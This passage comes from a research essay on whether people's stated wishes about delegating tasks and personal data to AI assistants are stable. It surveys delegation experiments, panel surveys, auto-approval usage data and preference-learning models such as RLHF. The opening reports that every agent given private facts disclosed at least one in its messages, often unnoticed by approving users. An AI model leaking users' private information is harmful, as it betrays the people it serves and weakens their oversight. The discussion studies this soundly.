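But the gap closed partly because concern rose when the agent had no facts. Compared with approving every message, approving only flagged ones raised concern by 1.0 point in that case and lowered it by 0.8 when the agent had the private facts. Perhaps people with no private facts at risk noticed mainly that the agent could now act without their approval. Their willingness to use the agent didn't differ significantly between the three levels of autonomy.

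Approval was also a weak safeguard. Every agent with access to the private facts included at least one in its messages, yet 37% of these agents' users said the messages contained nothing sensitive. Even when people had to approve each message, 19 of 50 didn't notice the private facts. Most of those who noticed and could edit the messages took something out. Anyone reading a log of the other approvals would probably think people had agreed to share facts they had listed as private a few minutes earlier.

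### The value of deciding for oneself

People may want to approve an AI's actions because they expect to catch its mistakes, or because they value making the decision themselves. In 2014 the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz published a way to tell these motives apart. A participant could make a decision that affected her earnings or hand it to someone else, and she stated the minimum effort the other person must put in for her to hand it over. At that minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over should be worth the same to her.

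Each option also amounted to a lottery, with set chances of set payments. The researchers later had her value each lottery separately, with no decision attached. Suppose she valued the lottery from handing over control at $11 and the one from keeping it at $10. Since she had treated the two options as equal when control was at stake, keeping control must have been worth $1 to her. The large majority of participants placed a positive value on control.

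*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, that measured how willing people were to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. People delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. The researchers conclude that much of what looks like distrust of algorithms may be a wish to decide for oneself.

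The wish for control can't be the whole explanation. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment in which people could let one of two algorithms choose lotteries for them. Most were happy to delegate to an algorithm that maximised the expected payout, but noticeably fewer delegated to one that tried to predict what they would have chosen themselves. Both algorithms took the decision away from them, so a wish for control should have made people equally reluctant to use either. This is awkward for anyone building a personal assistant, which resembles the less popular algorithm.

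Some decisions are also unpleasant to make. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 people a choice between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven. They could decide themselves or delegate the decision. Some people could delegate to an AI, and others to another participant. In the first experiment, mostly with students, 17% delegated to the AI and 7% to the person. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, 28% delegated to the AI and 18% to the person.

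So people preferred the AI to another person, as in the hiring and forecasting experiments, but most still made the decision themselves. People who found the decision very difficult were more likely to delegate it (41%) than those who found it very easy (17%). Hüholt and Szech think people delegate partly to escape responsibility, and persuade themselves that the AI is good at moral decisions so they can delegate with a clear conscience. Consistent with this, people who could delegate to the AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could delegate to a human instead rated AI at 2.47 in both cases.

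The effect is small, and people more often gave a different reason for delegating. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Those who said the AI would decide better may have been sincere, or they may have persuaded themselves of it, as Hüholt and Szech suspect.

Delegating can also affect what people want done. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* reports on experiments where people faced a conflict between their own interests and the group's. They kept full control of their agents by writing the rules, goals or prompts, but delegating still seemed to shift their preferences. If that holds outside the laboratory, a developer can't assume that people want their agents to do what they would do themselves.

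### How the form of the question changes the answer

People answering a yes-or-no question have to decide how much delegation counts as a "yes". Across all the tasks in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people gave the AI at least a little of the work in 84% of answers, "a lot" or more in 41%, and everything in 15%. Someone who always wants an AI to do "a moderate amount" could truthfully answer yes at one time and no at another.

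A forced choice between an AI and a human leaves out the option of the two working together. In the same survey, people trusted human workers (3.41 out of 5) more than AI agents (3.02), but they trusted a human and an AI working together (3.43) about as much as a human alone. For personal data there may be further options. *The Digital Autonomy Machine Experiment* includes handing control to a collective body as well as to an automated system.

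A little information can also change people's preferences. Sunstein and Reisch (2023), in *Do People Like Algorithms?*, found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm when they knew nothing about either. A very brief account of the data behind the algorithm shifted opinion strongly towards it. But *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025), a survey in six countries, found that a strong majority preferred humans, perhaps partly because most of the ten decisions it asked about involved serious risks. Neither result contradicts Hüholt and Szech's, because their participants could keep the decision for themselves and never had to choose between the AI and another person.

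People may also judge an option differently when they see it beside another. An assistant that gets 92% of bookings right might sound good by itself but poor next to one that gets 97% right. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) reports three experiments in which 841 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers side by side. The decisions concerned money or romance, and the options varied in how much control people kept and how good the outcomes were. Both mattered, though how much depended on the context, and there was little sign that people reject algorithms by default. A permission screen usually shows only one assistant, so answers from a side-by-side survey may not apply there.

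Finally, Hüholt and Szech's second experiment shows what happens when a decision has real consequences:

| Available delegate | Delegated a hypothetical donation | Delegated a real donation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 26% | 30% |
| Another participant | 21% | 16% |

The AI's lead over a person was 14 percentage points when money was at stake, but only 5 when the decision was hypothetical. The overall rate of delegation was about 23% in both versions, so looking only at the total would have missed this difference. The versions also differed in effort, because people who kept a hypothetical decision never had to make it. That could explain why fewer people delegated to the AI in the hypothetical version, but not why more delegated to a person.

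Researchers can give people's answers real consequences by paying them according to what they answer. *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, varies how much people earn for ceding control to find out how large a payment they require. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people choose whether an AI agent should pick lotteries for them based on their written instructions or on their past choices, and their bonus can depend on what the agent picks. Payment works well for lotteries, but it's much harder to set a fair amount for the embarrassment of an assistant telling someone's employer about a medical appointment.

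### What to fix before asking again

If Wheeler and colleagues repeated their survey in six months with the same people and assigned the tasks at random again, four in five people would get a different finance task. Someone who first considered an AI that analyses accounts might now consider one that cancels subscriptions, and we couldn't tell from her new answer whether she still held her old one. Asking whether AI may "handle your finances" has the same problem, because she may imagine a different task each time without the researchers knowing.

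A usable question has to specify the action, the information the AI will use, who will receive that information, and whether the person approves the action first. "May an AI manage your appointments?" gives only a vague action and omits the rest. "May an AI agent book a dentist's appointment for you, telling the dentist only when you are free and asking you before it confirms?" is much more specific. The question should also make clear whether the answer will have any real effect.

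No question can specify every detail that might affect the answer. Even a well-defined task includes easy and hard cases, and in Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues' *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), people decide case by case what to pass to an AI. Adding details also multiplies the number of questions. Combining 45 tasks with three levels of approval and three kinds of recipient would take 405 questions, and each answer would apply to only a narrow set of situations.

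The slip-rate method could help researchers decide which details to include in a question. They could ask some people the identical question twice in one sitting and ask others two versions that differ in one detail, such as whether the AI needs approval. If 18% of answers change in the first group and 30% in the second, people care about approval and the question must specify it. If only 19% change in the second group, the detail probably isn't worth the extra questions. Researchers should compare each person's two answers rather than the group averages, because opposite shifts could cancel out in an average. Only once the question specifies the details that matter would a changed answer from Anna six months later be reasonable evidence about her, rather than about how she filled in missing details.

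## Do these wishes last as people gain experience with AI?

Anna's answer in January may be a guess about an assistant she has hardly used. By June she may have seen it book ten appointments correctly and then tell her dentist something she wanted to keep private. To learn how such experience changes people's answers, researchers have to follow the same people over time, and few have. Wheeler and colleagues call for studies of whether people keep the same limits on an AI's authority after it succeeds or fails, and as their trust in it changes.

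### Six surveys in ten months

The closest thing to such a study is a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, describes six waves of questions, two months apart, from September 2024 to July 2025. The participants were American adults who used AI systems such as ChatGPT or Siri, or were open to using them. *From Creepiness to Delegation*, by Ehrhardt, reports that 1,007 people took part in the first wave and 434 in the sixth.

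The last questionnaire, IWM's *AI Trends_Wave6*, lists eight writing tasks, including a work email, a job application and a condolence card. For each, people chose how much help they would want: full automation, the AI leading and asking them for confirmation when appropriate, themselves leading with help from the AI, or no AI. This is a fairly good delegation question because every answer shows how much control the person would keep.

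The data-sharing questions are vaguer. People rated ten statements, half about feeling uneasy or invaded and half about giving AI access to personal information. One was that it would be acceptable for AI to have "a detailed profile of my person". Anna could picture a phone's voice assistant in one wave and a chatbot that remembers her medical questions in the next.

| What people rated | Questions | Waves | Agreement within the scale (Cronbach's alpha) |
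|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI help they want with writing | 8 | All six | 0.81, rising to 0.86 |
| Comfort with delegating types of task | 7 | All six | 0.82, rising to 0.87 |
| Letting AI make decisions | 10 | All six | 0.91, rising to 0.94 |
| Privacy and disclosure to AI | 10 | All six | 0.90, rising to 0.94 |
| Letting AI act on their behalf | 14 | Sixth only | 0.92 |

The figures in the last column come from IWM's *Database API Reference*. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely people's answers to the questions in one scale agree, up to a maximum of 1. If all the questions in a scale vary about equally, the rises in alpha mean that the average correlation between two writing tasks went from 0.34 to 0.43, and between two disclosure statements from 0.48 to 0.60.

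People's answers became more consistent with each other as the study went on. They may have been forming a general view of AI and applying it to everything, or people whose answers were less consistent may have dropped out.

But alpha doesn't measure stability over time. Someone who felt relaxed about AI in May and wary in July could give ten matching answers each time, and alpha would be high in both waves even though she had changed her mind. The reference gives no correlations between waves for single questions or whole scales, and IWM doesn't seem to have published any elsewhere, so we don't know how often people repeated their answers.

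IWM could use its data to work out whether people's wishes last as they gain experience with AI. With six waves, it could also use Heise's method to separate lasting change from errors in people's answers.

### The reported decline

The only available account of how the answers changed is a second-hand summary by WRKdefined, a podcast network. It covers a six-wave study of more than 1,000 Americans over ten months, which is almost certainly this panel. WRKdefined reports that people became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. Their willingness to delegate stayed fairly steady for professional writing but fell markedly in personal contexts. WRKdefined describes this as calibration, meaning that people learned where AI suited them rather than handing over more as they got used to it.

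That is plausible. Someone who has had an AI write a condolence card may think it reads well and still feel uncomfortable sending it, whereas a meeting summary only has to be accurate. But the summary of the results gives no figures, and the direction of the change is unusually easy to get wrong. On the writing questions, 1 means full automation and 4 means no AI, and the reference doesn't mark these answers as reversed. High scores on the disclosure scale also mean more reluctance, so a falling average on either scale would mean that people had become more willing. The researchers presumably took this into account, but nobody can check without the numbers.

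Dropout alone could also produce a decline. Suppose nobody ever changed their mind, but 60% of the 573 people missing from the last wave would have let an AI write a personal letter, compared with 50% of the 434 who took part. The measured share would still fall from 56% to 50%.

However, the questionnaire ends immediately for anyone who neither uses AI nor is open to using it in the next couple of months. Someone who had given up on AI completely by July would therefore be missing from the data instead of being counted as unwilling, which would hide part of any real decline.

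Ehrhardt's analysis gets around some of this by comparing people with their own averages. He tests whether people who find their favourite AI more useful or creepier than they usually do have a different level of trust in it two months later, and whether changes in trust come before changes in willingness to delegate. He also tests whether losses affect people more than gains. If they do, one bad experience could undo several good ones, and an assistant that performed equally well all year could still lose permissions.

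Only the last wave included the questions most like an assistant's permission settings, which covered whether people would let an AI do 14 things on their behalf, such as replying to private messages from friends, scheduling medical appointments or choosing who they date. Nobody answered these questions twice, so they provide no evidence about stability.

The ready-made score for these questions may also be wrong because it may count "not applicable to me", which has the code 6, as a higher answer than "definitely yes", which has the code 5. The reference gives the score's range as 1 to 6 and doesn't list "not applicable" as missing, although it does treat "prefer not to say" as missing for questions about gender and income. If the score includes the 6s, a married woman who answers "probably not" to 11 questions and "not applicable" to the three about dating would score 2.9 instead of 2.0.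 Researchers should check this before using the data.

In the same wave, IWM asked people whether they had become more or less willing to delegate since the study began. After only two weeks, most participants in the Copenhagen apple experiment couldn't say whether they had changed their answers, so people's recollections after ten months are probably poor evidence of change. It would be useful to compare them with the answers the same people gave.

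### Changed beliefs and changed tastes

Even a perfect measurement of the change in Anna's answer would not show whether she had learned something about the AI or come to care about different things.

Suppose a successful booking by her assistant is worth 10 to her and a botched one costs her 40. If she thinks the assistant will succeed with probability p, delegating is worth

10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

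Delegating is worth more than zero only if p, the chance of success, is above 80%. In January she puts p at 75%, so delegating is worth −2.5 and she says no. By June she puts it at 85%, so delegating is worth +2.5 and she says yes. Her answer has reversed, even though she values a good booking and dislikes a bad one exactly as much as before.

A change in how much Anna cares about an outcome can have the same effect. If she starts to care more about letting people down, so that a botched booking counts as a loss of 60, she needs to be at least 86% confident (60 / 70). Her 85% is no longer enough, so she goes back to saying no, though her opinion of the assistant hasn't changed. In general, the break-even point is the loss from failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from success.

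How much control she keeps also affects the calculation. If she can check each booking before the assistant confirms it, she might lose only 5 from a mistake, for the time spent correcting it. The break-even point then falls to 33%. Her tastes could stay the same even if she wants to approve every booking in January and is happy to skip approval in June.

If beliefs drive people's answers, those answers should become more stable with experience. Suppose Anna judges her assistant only by its success rate so far. After six successes in seven bookings, the rate is 86% and she delegates. One failure lowers it to 75%, and she stops. After 85 successes in 100 bookings, one more failure lowers the rate only from 85% to 84%, and she carries on. A new user can therefore reasonably regret delegating and withdraw permission after a single mistake that an experienced user would hardly react to.

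If the experienced user withdraws permission too, she may be overreacting, or the failure may have taught her something about herself, such as that telling a client she had missed the meeting was much worse than she had imagined. The second case is hard to classify because her belief about how a failure would feel has changed, but in the formula this looks like a change of taste, since failure now counts as worse.

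People seem to learn more slowly than they should. In an experiment on reliance on a multipurpose AI, participants revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, implies. If the evidence justified raising her estimate from 75% to 85%, Anna would raise it only to about 80%, where she is indifferent and might answer yes or no more or less at random.

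The participants also carried expectations over from one task to the next. Their reliance on the AI depended more on how accurate they believed it was than on how confident they were in their own ability. A botched restaurant booking could therefore make Anna less willing to let the AI summarise her email, although the two tasks have little in common. If so, a developer who saw several of her permissions change in the same week might be seeing one change of belief rather than several new preferences.

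But beliefs about AI's performance only partly explain people's willingness to delegate to it. Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* describes an experiment in which company founders read either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI. Those who read the optimistic version estimated AI's performance about 5 percentage points higher than those who read the pessimistic one, and were about 4 points more willing to delegate to AI alone. Yet founders with similar estimates differed widely in their willingness to delegate. Among those who thought AI matched humans on about half of customer-service inquiries, some would delegate to it and others would not. In terms of the example, they had the same p but different break-even points.

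Some of that difference is probably taste, but not necessarily all of it. A founder whose customers spend $10,000 each has more to lose from a bad reply than one whose customers spend $10, even if both care equally about money. The founders may also have disagreed about things a single estimate didn't capture, such as how bad the AI's mistakes would be or whether anyone would notice them in time.

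Similarly, Ehrhardt found in his doctoral thesis that people often see AI as riskier and less trustworthy than human experts but still prefer it in certain situations, according to IWM's summary, *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026). He also found that trusting AI doesn't automatically lead people to delegate to it. Their willingness to transfer responsibility to a technical system at all matters more. If a developer shows Anna that her assistant is 95% accurate, she may change her belief about it but still give the same answer.

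### How similar people drift apart

Experience with AI can move people in different directions. Researchers who followed 875 store managers working with an AI system found signs that the managers were polarising. Those who recognised what the AI could do were very willing to delegate to it and worked with it more over time, while the others tended to reduce its role.

The researchers used a hidden Markov model, in which each person is in one of a few states at any time, such as "willing" or "reluctant". Nobody can observe the state directly, so the researchers infer it from behaviour. A person's probability of delegating depends on their state, and transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one state to another by the next period.

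As an invented example, suppose a willing manager hands over 80% of decisions, a reluctant one hands over 20%, and the model gives a 95% chance that a particular manager is willing. If she then makes one decision herself, the estimate falls only to 83%. A reluctant manager is four times as likely to do that, but willing managers sometimes do it too. If she makes three decisions in a row herself, the estimate falls to 23% (ignoring the small chance that she changes state in between). The model thus treats one unusual choice as variation and a run of them as a probable change, much as the slip-rate method distinguishes an error from a change of mind.

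In the store study, how managers judged the AI's performance over time affected how willing they were to delegate, and that willingness then affected how capable they thought the AI was. This feedback loop could make managers diverge even if they started out nearly the same.

Suppose two managers have the same tastes. Each gains 10 from a good decision by the AI and loses 40 from a bad one, so delegating breaks even if the AI succeeds 80% of the time. It actually succeeds 85% of the time. The first manager initially estimates 82%, so she delegates, sees the results and raises her estimate towards 85%. The second starts only four points lower, at 78%, and doesn't delegate. If she learns about the AI only by using it, she never sees the results that would correct her estimate, and a year later she will still refuse to delegate.

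The second manager would give much the same answer on a retest because she has stopped collecting evidence. A developer can therefore learn little from her consistency about whether she would still give that answer if she knew how well the AI performed. A short trial in which she could see the AI's decisions without acting on them would be more informative than asking her again.

The first manager could also be stuck if the AI got worse, but probably not for long, because she keeps seeing its mistakes. So mistaken refusals may last longer than mistaken permissions. Some of the stability of refusals in the medical studies might have a similar cause, since a patient who declines a treatment never finds out how she would have coped with it.

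Managers who were very willing to delegate also tended to perform better. Delegating may have helped them, but better managers may also have been quicker to see what the AI was good at, or may have had stores where its advice worked well, so the result doesn't show that the reluctant managers were wrong to refuse.

### What experienced users do

Records of behaviour avoid some of the problems of surveys, since people don't always know how much they delegate. *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements* reports an experiment in which 397 people wrote personal and professional texts with an AI. They tended to underestimate how much the AI had contributed, especially to the professional texts. People probably made the same error when answering IWM's question about how many tasks they had completed "entirely using AI assistance" in the past two months.

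Anthropic published usage data for its coding agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026. New users ran about 20% of sessions with full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step. Experienced users did so in over 40% of sessions, but they also interrupted the agent more often.

Those two findings are compatible. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing the next one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns approval off, interrupting is her main way to stop it. Experienced users may want about as much control as they did at the beginning and have found a less tedious way to keep it. Someone who looked only at the auto-approval figures would conclude that they had become much more willing to delegate.

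Turning on auto-approval is about as ambiguous as a survey answer. It could mean that a user has more confidence in the agent, has moved on to projects where mistakes matter little, or is tired of clicking "approve".

The increase could also occur without anyone changing their setting. Heavy users are the people who kept using the product, and they may have differed from the others from the start. For example, 20 of 100 new users might use auto-approval while the other 80 approve every step. If 50 of those 80 find the constant requests annoying and leave, and all 20 auto-approval users stay, the share using auto-approval doubles to 40% (20 of the remaining 50).

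Dropout could explain the whole increase only if people who used auto-approval from the start were about 2.7 times as likely as everyone else to become experienced users. That is a large difference, so it seems more likely that at least some people changed how they worked. Researchers could check this by taking only people who reached, say, their 500th session and comparing their settings then with those they used in their first ten sessions.

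Programmers are also unusual in that they can often test whether the agent's work runs and undo it if it doesn't, so they get quick feedback and most failures do little harm. If Anna's assistant writes something tactless to her sister, Anna finds out only if her sister tells her, and she can't undo it. We shouldn't expect her to hand over more control at the same rate, or necessarily at all. The reported difference in the IWM panel between professional and personal writing would fit this, if it holds up.

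### When the AI changes too

Most retests assume that the thing people are asked about stays the same, as bags of apples mostly do over two weeks. AI systems changed between the waves of the IWM panel, and participants answered many of the questions with their favourite AI in mind, which could be a different product each time. Faller and colleagues cite the arrival of Apple Intelligence on people's devices in 2024 as one reason for the study. In April 2025, between the fourth and fifth waves, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations rather than only on selected details it had saved. Someone who accepted "a detailed profile" in March and rejected it in May may have been judging two different products by the same standard.

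Design changes can alter how much people delegate even if the AI doesn't become more capable. In the writing experiment, people who used a more humanlike AI saw it as more trustworthy and intelligent, prompted it more often and adopted more of its text, particularly in professional tasks. If a developer gives an assistant a warmer voice, its users may start to delegate more, and nobody could tell from the usage data alone that the voice was the reason.

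People's workplaces change as well. In an American workforce survey, the share of employees who strongly agreed that their employer had communicated a clear plan for AI rose from 15% in 2024 to 26% in a later round. Employees with such a plan were nearly five times as likely to feel comfortable using AI, though their employers may also differ in other ways that affect comfort. An employee could easily become more willing to delegate to AI at work because her company now allows it, while what she wants from AI at home stays the same.

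Opinion polls can't separate these causes, because they usually report averages, not the same individuals' answers over time. Gallup found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The first and last figures are almost identical, but anywhere from 1% to 79% of people could have changed their answer between 2023 and 2026.

The polls also measure views of AI's overall effects rather than willingness to delegate to it. Between 2023 and 2025, a period that includes the whole IWM panel, Americans became less likely to say that AI did more harm than good. During the panel, according to WRKdefined, participants became less willing to delegate to AI. Someone can become more optimistic about what AI will do for medicine and also decide that she would rather write her own letters. Improved poll results are therefore the wrong evidence for relaxing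 an assistant's default permissions.

Researchers could separate the effects of experience from the effects of a changing world by adding new participants in every wave. If the newcomers in July answered like the people who had been in the panel since September, any change since September probably came from something that affected everybody, such as a new product or a scandal. If only the long-standing participants had become less willing, repeated questioning or selective dropout would be a more likely cause. To isolate the effect of experience with AI, researchers would also need to compare people who had used it a lot with similar people who had not.

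Researchers could also keep beliefs about the AI's performance constant by stating that performance in the question. Instead of asking Anna whether her assistant may book appointments, they could ask whether she would use one that gets 75 of 100 bookings right, and then one that gets 85 right. If she says no to the first and yes to the second in both January and June, her taste has probably stayed the same, even if she has changed her answer about the assistant on her phone.

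## What does a model learn from answers that change?

Suppose a developer has a year of Anna's answers about what her assistant may do, and wants to fit a model to them. Preference learning usually starts with pairs. Someone sees two options, such as two draft replies to an email, and picks the better one. The developer then gives every option a score, choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the Bradley–Terry model only the difference between two scores matters. If people picked A over B in a share p of comparisons, the best-fitting difference is

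d = ln(p / (1 − p))

Statisticians call this the log-odds. An even split gives 0, 60% gives 0.41 and 90% gives 2.20. The value is negative below 50%, so 30% gives −0.85.

Nobody can compare every possible pair of replies, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict scores for replies it hasn't seen. They then train the AI, which they call the policy, to produce replies that score highly. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a newer one, direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the AI directly on the comparisons. Keswani and colleagues point out that both methods assume people's preferences stay the same.

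The formula estimates how strongly people feel only from how consistently they choose. If Anna always picks the aisle seat but hardly cares, the fitted difference will be very large. If she cares a lot about both privacy and convenience, and they favor different options, her choices will be mixed and the fitted difference will be close to zero. The formula therefore treats any inconsistency in her answers, whatever its cause, as a weak preference.

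### Slips, changes of mind and hidden situations

Slips pull the fitted differences towards zero. Suppose that without slips Anna would refuse to share her bank statements 95% of the time and her calendar 80% of the time, which gives differences of 2.94 and 1.39. But the question about bank statements is confusing, and she gives the wrong answer to it one time in five. She now refuses to share them only 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2), and the difference for bank statements falls to 1.21. The model would then rank her calendar as more sensitive than her bank statements.

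As long as Anna slips less than half the time, though, the sign of her estimated preference stays right. A developer who only needs to know whether she prefers to share or not can make up for slips by collecting more answers. When she only slightly prefers one option and slips 20% of the time, it takes about 2.8 times as many answers as it would without slips (1 / 0.6²). That is practical when thousands of people supply the answers, but not when they all have to come from Anna.

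More answers don't help if Anna has changed her mind. Suppose she approves of delegating a task 90% of the time early in the year and 30% of the time later, and the developer has equally many answers from each period. The early answers alone would give a score difference of 2.20, and the later ones −0.85. Together they give 60% approval and a difference of 0.41, a mild preference for delegating that she never had. An assistant that acted on it late in the year would go against her wishes 70% of the time. Ten times as much data from the same two periods would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

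The pooled figure also depends on when the developer asked. If three quarters of the answers came from the early period, Anna would appear to approve 75% of the time, and the difference would be 1.10.

The same thing happens if she never changed her mind but the data leave out the situation. She might approve 90% of replies to a delivery firm and 30% of replies to her sister. If the developer recorded who each reply was for, the model can fit a separate score to each case and account for both rates. If not, the model again fits a single score of 0.41, and the assistant replies to her sister even though she would usually disapprove.

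A third Anna might be torn about every reply, all year, and approve 60% of the time. The model can't tell these three people apart, but a retest can at least pick out the one who changed her mind:

| Anna's real preference | Two early answers differ | An early and a later answer differ | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed from 90% to 30% approval | 18% | 66% | 0.41 |
| Depends on the recipient, whom the question doesn't name | 48% | 48% | 0.41 |
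| Torn, with 60% approval throughout | 48% | 48% | 0.41 |

To separate the last two, the developer would have to name the recipient and ask again.

### Choosing who gets the kidney

The best evidence on how changing answers affect fitted models comes from the two studies of kidney allocation. Boerstler and colleagues recruited people for up to ten sessions and analysed the answers of 19 out of 30 in the first study and 52 out of 82 in the second. In the second study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, their ability to work afterwards and their weight.

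Six pairs of patients came up in every session. On the three easy pairs, where one patient had the clearly stronger case, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs, they did so 86 to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave their usual answer every time on every pair.

Wrong clicks can't explain much of the change in people's answers. In the second study, people saw which patient they were about to choose and could go back, but they did so in fewer than 2% of cases. The changes are a problem for anyone fitting a model, because choices between closely matched patients are the most informative about where someone draws the line. People answer easy pairs consistently, but the developer could have guessed most of those answers.

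Boerstler and colleagues also found that models fitted to one person's separate sessions agreed on about 80% of cases, while models of different people agreed on about 73%. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because each within-person model was fitted to only one session's data, while the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's data.

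Keswani and colleagues repeated the design in 2025 with eight features and 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. They showed six pairs twice in each session, and people departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

Those figures are minority shares, not flip rates, and they make the answers look less random than they are. Each pair appears six times over three sessions, so someone who answered by tossing a coin would usually pick one patient more often than the other by chance. Her minority share would average about 34%, not 50%. A figure of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to coin-tossing.

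Models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12. Fitting error should be about the same whatever the gap, so this probably reflects some real change within days. But the gap accounts for only about 1% of the variation in agreement.

The researchers split people at the median on both kinds of stability, which gave four groups:

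| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from session to session | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started by using more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Weighed many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many features and kept changing the weights |

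They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 80% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the last group than in the first. When they instead trained one language model on everybody's choices together, the gap was only 5 points, but mostly because it was worse for everyone. (That was GPT-2, a model from 2019, so its accuracy is no guide to what current systems could do with the same data.)

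The 16-point gap exists partly because the researchers grouped people by how inconsistent their answers were, and inconsistent answers are harder to predict whatever causes them. A better test of whether changing preferences do damage is whether a model's predictions get worse over time. In Keswani and colleagues' fitted trend, the error of models trained on the first session rises from about 27% on the tenth later choice to 31% on the 240th for the least stable group, and from 15% to 17% for the most stable group. Models of the least stable people also got significantly worse over time when trained on the third or fourth session, but not the second. The models therefore do get worse over time, but most of the gap between the groups was there from the start.

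I don't expect the exact numbers to hold for delegation. The participants were laypeople deciding about invented strangers, and the study lasted little more than a week. Anna has years of experience with her own email, which may make her answers more stable, but her settings may stay in force for years while the assistant changes. Each kidney question also spelled out all eight features, whereas "May an AI answer your email?" gives almost no details, so answers to it could easily be less stable. The general pattern should still carry over. People answer least consistently when the choice is close, and a model works worst for people whose answers are inconsistent.

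### How predictable anyone can be

If Anna repeats only 80% of her answers, a model that predicts 80% of them is as accurate as asking her again, even though 80% sounds mediocre.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used this comparison to judge simulated survey respondents. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then answered questions in the role of each person. On the General Social Survey, people repeated 81% of their answers after two weeks, and the simulations matched 69%. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's headline result of 85%.

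A later version of the paper used a newer model and gave it people's survey answers as well as their interviews. These simulations matched about 73% of people's answers, while people repeated their own answers about 80% of the time. Simulations given only demographic details matched about 60%, and their answers were closer to those of a simulation given no information about the person than to the person's own.

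A good model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, although people often treat self-consistency as the ceiling. If Anna says yes to a question 90% of the time, two of her answers match 82% of the time. A model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, because only Anna's answer varies in that comparison. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) draws the same distinction between a model that does as well as a typical human rater and an ideal model with no noise of its own. If all the survey questions had been yes-or-no and everyone equally consistent, 80% self-agreement would imply a limit of about 89%. The simulations, at 73%, would then have quite a lot of room to improve.

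A model's correlation with people's answers can be no higher than the square root of the answers' reliability. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) gives an extreme example from ratings of how safe streets look. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, so even a model that predicted the true ratings perfectly could reach a correlation of no more than 0.37 with single ratings.

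Dividing a model's accuracy by people's self-consistency can also make the model look better than it is when random guessing scores high. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions and repeated 88 of them at least two weeks later. They then built a "digital twin" of each person from the answers to the other questions. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, people scored 81.7% at matching their own earlier answers, and the twins scored 71.7%. The ratio is 88%, but random guessing scored 59.2%, so the twins covered only 56% of the gap between guessing and self-consistency.

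Human inconsistency doesn't explain all of the remaining gap between the twins' answers and people's. About 45% of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death and prevented a disease with a 10% risk, and that share was almost identical both times they were asked. Only 4% of the twins refused it. Noise in people's answers wouldn't produce this difference, so the twins are systematically wrong about people's preferences here.

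Choices with money at stake seem even harder to predict. In the later version of Park and colleagues' study, people's decisions in economic games differed from their own decisions two weeks earlier by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and no simulation based on a description of the person clearly did better. So a model could learn from a long interview what Anna would say about sharing and still predict what she would share no better than if it guessed the average.

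The ceiling also depends on the time between test and retest. Respondents to the Swiss water survey repeated 80% of their choices within minutes but only 63% after six months. A developer who trains a model in January and relies on it in June should compare its accuracy with people's consistency over five months, not two weeks.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Developers of general-purpose AI systems often pay people to compare outputs, but few seem to check whether the same rater would make the same choice again. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review that found most major RLHF papers didn't even report how much different raters agreed.

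The newest retest is small but unusually relevant, because it concerns how an AI should use what it remembers about people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two responses they would rather receive. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 comparisons again and preferred the same response in 68% of them. They repeated their choice in 17 of the 29 comparisons (59%) where they had first called the preferred response only slightly better, and in 34 of the other 46 (74%).

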